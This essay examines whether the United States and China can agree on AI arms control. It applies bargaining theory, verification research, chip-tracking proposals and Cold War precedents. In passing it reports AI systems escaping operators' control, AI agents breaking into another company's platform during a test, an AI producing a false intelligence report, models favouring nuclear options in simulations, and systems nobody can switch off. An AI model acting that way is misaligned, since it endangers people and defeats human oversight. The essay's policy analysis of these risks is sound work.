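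Suppose a rising state would win a war 30 per cent of the time today and 80 per cent of the time from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect to keep roughly 70 per cent of what they are disputing, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, it will have to settle for about 20 per cent. The rising state could concede everything this year to prevent a war, but its rival would still have to settle for about 20 per cent in every later year. The declining state needs a promise that the rising state won't use its new strength later, and no court or police force can enforce that promise.

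In 1914 Austrian and German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. In his account, a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

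In Fearon's model, each government understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so the distrust comes from the situation. Two governments with the same ideology could face it too. This seriously weakens the claim that enmity is the main obstacle to cooperation.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war. One kind begins when states bargain over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever gains them can demand more later. Advanced chips also confer power. If Washington sold China more of them in return for safety commitments, it would strengthen the country whose commitments it was relying on.

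Powell also doubts that better information always calms a rivalry. During 1939, Britain grew more confident that it understood what Hitler wanted, and because it wasn't willing to give him that, war became more likely. If American and Chinese officials learn more about each other's plans for AI, they may be reassured or may find that their fears were justified.

AI could shift power faster than armies or factories have, especially if a country can use its best systems to build better ones. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create openings for a disarming strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications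 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats their view as an example of hype about military AI.

Her scepticism has some basis. The United States knew in the late 1940s that its nuclear monopoly would end, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. China and the United States both have nuclear forces that make a preventive attack extremely dangerous. But the commitment problem can ruin an agreement long before it causes a war. A government that expects to be far ahead in two years has little reason to accept equal limits today, and its rival has little reason to believe it will still respect those limits once it is ahead. The Americans and Soviets signed SALT I when their nuclear forces were roughly level and new missiles took years to build.

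Fearon mentions that in the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its neighbours gain some too, so that they had less reason to fight. The leader in AI could likewise share its gains or limit them. For example, it could let a rival use its systems for medicine or science but keep the military uses to itself. But a system that is good at writing software for hospitals is probably also good at breaking into their networks, which makes it hard to share one use and withhold the other.

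### Enough openness, but not too much

If promises are unreliable, each side has to be able to check on the other. Coe and Vaynman think most arms control fails at this step. An inspected state has to be open enough for its rival to catch cheating in time, but not so open that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If catching cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even when both governments want one.

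A deal needs more monitoring when a state could cheat quickly, when a little cheating would matter a lot, or when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business. For example, a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters more if the other side has none. A state can accept less monitoring when the sites that inspectors need to visit also hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that without such secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could let the inspectors in.

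Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They couldn't agree on limits for land or air forces because those would have needed inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The R Street Institute cites the naval treaties as a warning against limits on AI. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade without any inspections.

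In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the Reagan administration demanded inspections of Soviet sites anywhere at any time. American officials later realised they couldn't accept the same inspections at home, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The 1987 treaty worked because the negotiators compromised. Inspectors got continuous access to one production site, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles were made.

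Iraq is the most instructive case for China. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as proof that he was hiding something. He was mostly hiding his own whereabouts. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while supporting plots to overthrow him.

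A ruling party that sees foreign visitors as agents of subversion will tolerate little inspection. An American inspector looking for a banned AI model in a Chinese data centre, for example, might come across the systems the party uses for surveillance or censorship. Ideology therefore obstructs cooperation, as it did with Moscow, by making the party afraid of inspection rather than less willing to avoid a catastrophe. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between two open societies than between an open one and a closed one.

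### Can anyone verify a limit on AI?

Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts. To explain why this stops some agreements and not others, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies on two measures: how easy it is to tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used for other things in the military and the economy.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
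|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible, with restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits possible, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". There, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn too much. A net for clearing rubbish from orbit, for instance, looks much like a weapon for catching satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail even after governments understand the technology better. The purpose of an AI system lies in its code, and a government that showed its code to a rival might give away the workings of many other weapons and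 products.

That argument is strong for software but weaker for hardware. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. In this respect AI is more like nuclear technology, where inspectors track uranium because it is scarce and hard to produce.

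*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how such a check might work. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of it to see whether the record matched the snapshots. The inspector wouldn't need to take the model away. The two governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so nobody could train a forbidden model on undeclared ones. The idea resembles the sensor in the 1987 treaty, which let inspectors check one thing without learning other secrets.

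Mauricio Baker and colleagues surveyed a wider range of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Because the layers are largely independent, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But they warn that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

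Even good verification tools would have limits. Counting chips doesn't show what a finished model can do. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit that was strict when signed could soon be loose. A stolen or downloaded model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. Hardware checks might one day verify a ban on very large training runs, but they would do little to show whether an army was letting AI choose its targets.

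### Does the shared chip supply chain help?

The Soviet Union built its own missiles from its own parts, so Washington had no commercial records to consult. China has relied heavily on chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese company makes. In principle, this makes an agreement much easier to verify, because the manufacturer knows how many chips it has shipped, and suppliers are already expected under the US rule of November 2026 to record whether a data centre checks who owns its customers. Washington could also use the supply chain to bargain, relaxing its controls if Beijing accepted monitoring and tightening them again if it found cheating. Tightening controls would be a more proportionate response to a small violation than tearing up a treaty.

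But Washington already uses the same supply chain to hold China back. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make exported AI chips report their location. The bill was meant to catch smugglers, but a treaty might need the same feature. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had a "backdoor". Nvidia said it didn't. If a chip reported its location to an American company, Beijing couldn't tell from the chip itself whether the purpose was safety, export enforcement or spying.

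Because of US export controls, a proposal to count chips looks to Chinese officials like another attempt to limit their supply, and their offers to talk about safety look to many Americans like an attempt to get the controls lifted. The Soviets had no reason to suspect that the test ban was a trade measure. Export controls also push China to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the smaller the share of its supply that foreign records cover. To use chips to verify an agreement, the two governments would have to start while China still bought a good share of them abroad, and they would probably need separate officials and rules for safety and for trade. Neither government has suggested such an arrangement.

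### The five Cold War conditions, applied to AI

Five conditions helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate: mutual vulnerability, near misses, rough parity, verification from a distance, and a small number of parties, all of them states. Some of these conditions hold for AI much more than others.

Some AI dangers threaten both the United States and China, while others threaten only one of them. An AI system that escapes its operators' control, or helps a terrorist make a virus, could hurt either country regardless of who built it, but a superior AI-guided navy would hurt only the side without one. Nuclear war threatened both the United States and the Soviet Union, whoever started it. War on the Rocks finds that Washington and Beijing both worry about the use of AI in nuclear decisions, and cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation. But it adds that Beijing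 also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's security, a concern Washington doesn't share.

Near misses have already happened. In July 2026 a swarm of American AI agents broke into another company's platform during a test. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing also came close to war that spring, during American operations against Iran, because an AI system had produced a false intelligence report. Near misses are most useful when officials have ideas ready, which is why unofficial contacts matter. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes Chinese and American scientists quietly continuing to meet to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of terms. Given how long the Lima sentence took to negotiate, it would help to have a shared vocabulary before an emergency.

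The two countries may be roughly equal in AI, but nobody can measure their relative capabilities the way SALT negotiators counted launchers, and the gap can change within months. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China is unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it has caught up. It may well feel the same about AI. Parity helps only if both governments expect it to last. If each thinks it may soon pull ahead, they face Fearon's problem again.

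Some verification is possible from a distance, because satellites can find a large data centre as easily as a missile field. But each side in the Cold War could learn most of what it needed to know by counting the other's silos, whereas nobody can learn anything about the models inside a data centre from a satellite image of its roof.

The last condition is the furthest from being met. In 1972 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. Today private companies build the leading American AI models, and several Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download, after which no government can recall them. In the race model, with an enmity of 0.5, μ at 1 and no information about capability, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. But the companies with the most powerful systems are nearly all in the United States or China, whose governments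 can regulate them. France and China stayed out of the test ban without wrecking it, and an agreement on AI could probably survive a few outsiders as long as they were well behind.

### What carries over from the Cold War

An incident line, like the hotline, can do without most of these conditions. In the worked example, it lowers p and leaves w unchanged. The original hotline's record is encouraging. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 2013 the Americans and Russians extended their nuclear risk-reduction centres to cyber crises. If AI wrote a false report, one government might want to ask the other about it before acting on it.

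Such measures are also easy to misuse or abandon. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, months after the interference had begun. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks argues that even abandoning a measure can be useful, because a government that suddenly stops following its usual practices gives the others some warning.

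Human control of nuclear launch carries over almost as well. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have each said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify these promises, but no leader has an obvious reason to break them, since handing the decision to a machine would mean giving up a leader's most important power. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that agreements on human involvement in early warning could come next. These would be more valuable but harder to arrange. Research cited in War on the Rocks found that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A president who relied on such a system's advice would still make the final decision, but would keep control only in a limited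 sense.

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends this kind of accident prevention because it wouldn't put unrealistic constraints on military innovation. People who oppose treaties can accept such measures too, as the R Street Institute does. They object to limits on what either country may build, as Dodge and Hochberg do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

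The differences make the Cold War a worse precedent for limits on AI capabilities. Satellites could count the weapons that Washington and Moscow limited, but nobody can count AI capabilities from space. AI also changes every few months, much faster than those weapons did, and the American and Chinese economies depend on it, whereas the weapons had no other use. A milder ideological quarrel would help the two governments begin talks and might lower their enmity a little, but it wouldn't remove any of these problems. Trade also gives them more to bargain with than the Americans and Soviets had. These advantages matter much less than the loss of an easy way to check compliance.

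Limits may still be possible. Satellites looked fanciful in 1946, and hardware checks may improve in the same way if governments pay for the research before they need it. In the meantime, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For instance, governments could check a promise not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids without inspecting each other's models, because the victim would notice an attack. They admit that a government could then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for an attack on a power grid, but it wouldn't work against an AI system that nobody can switch off.
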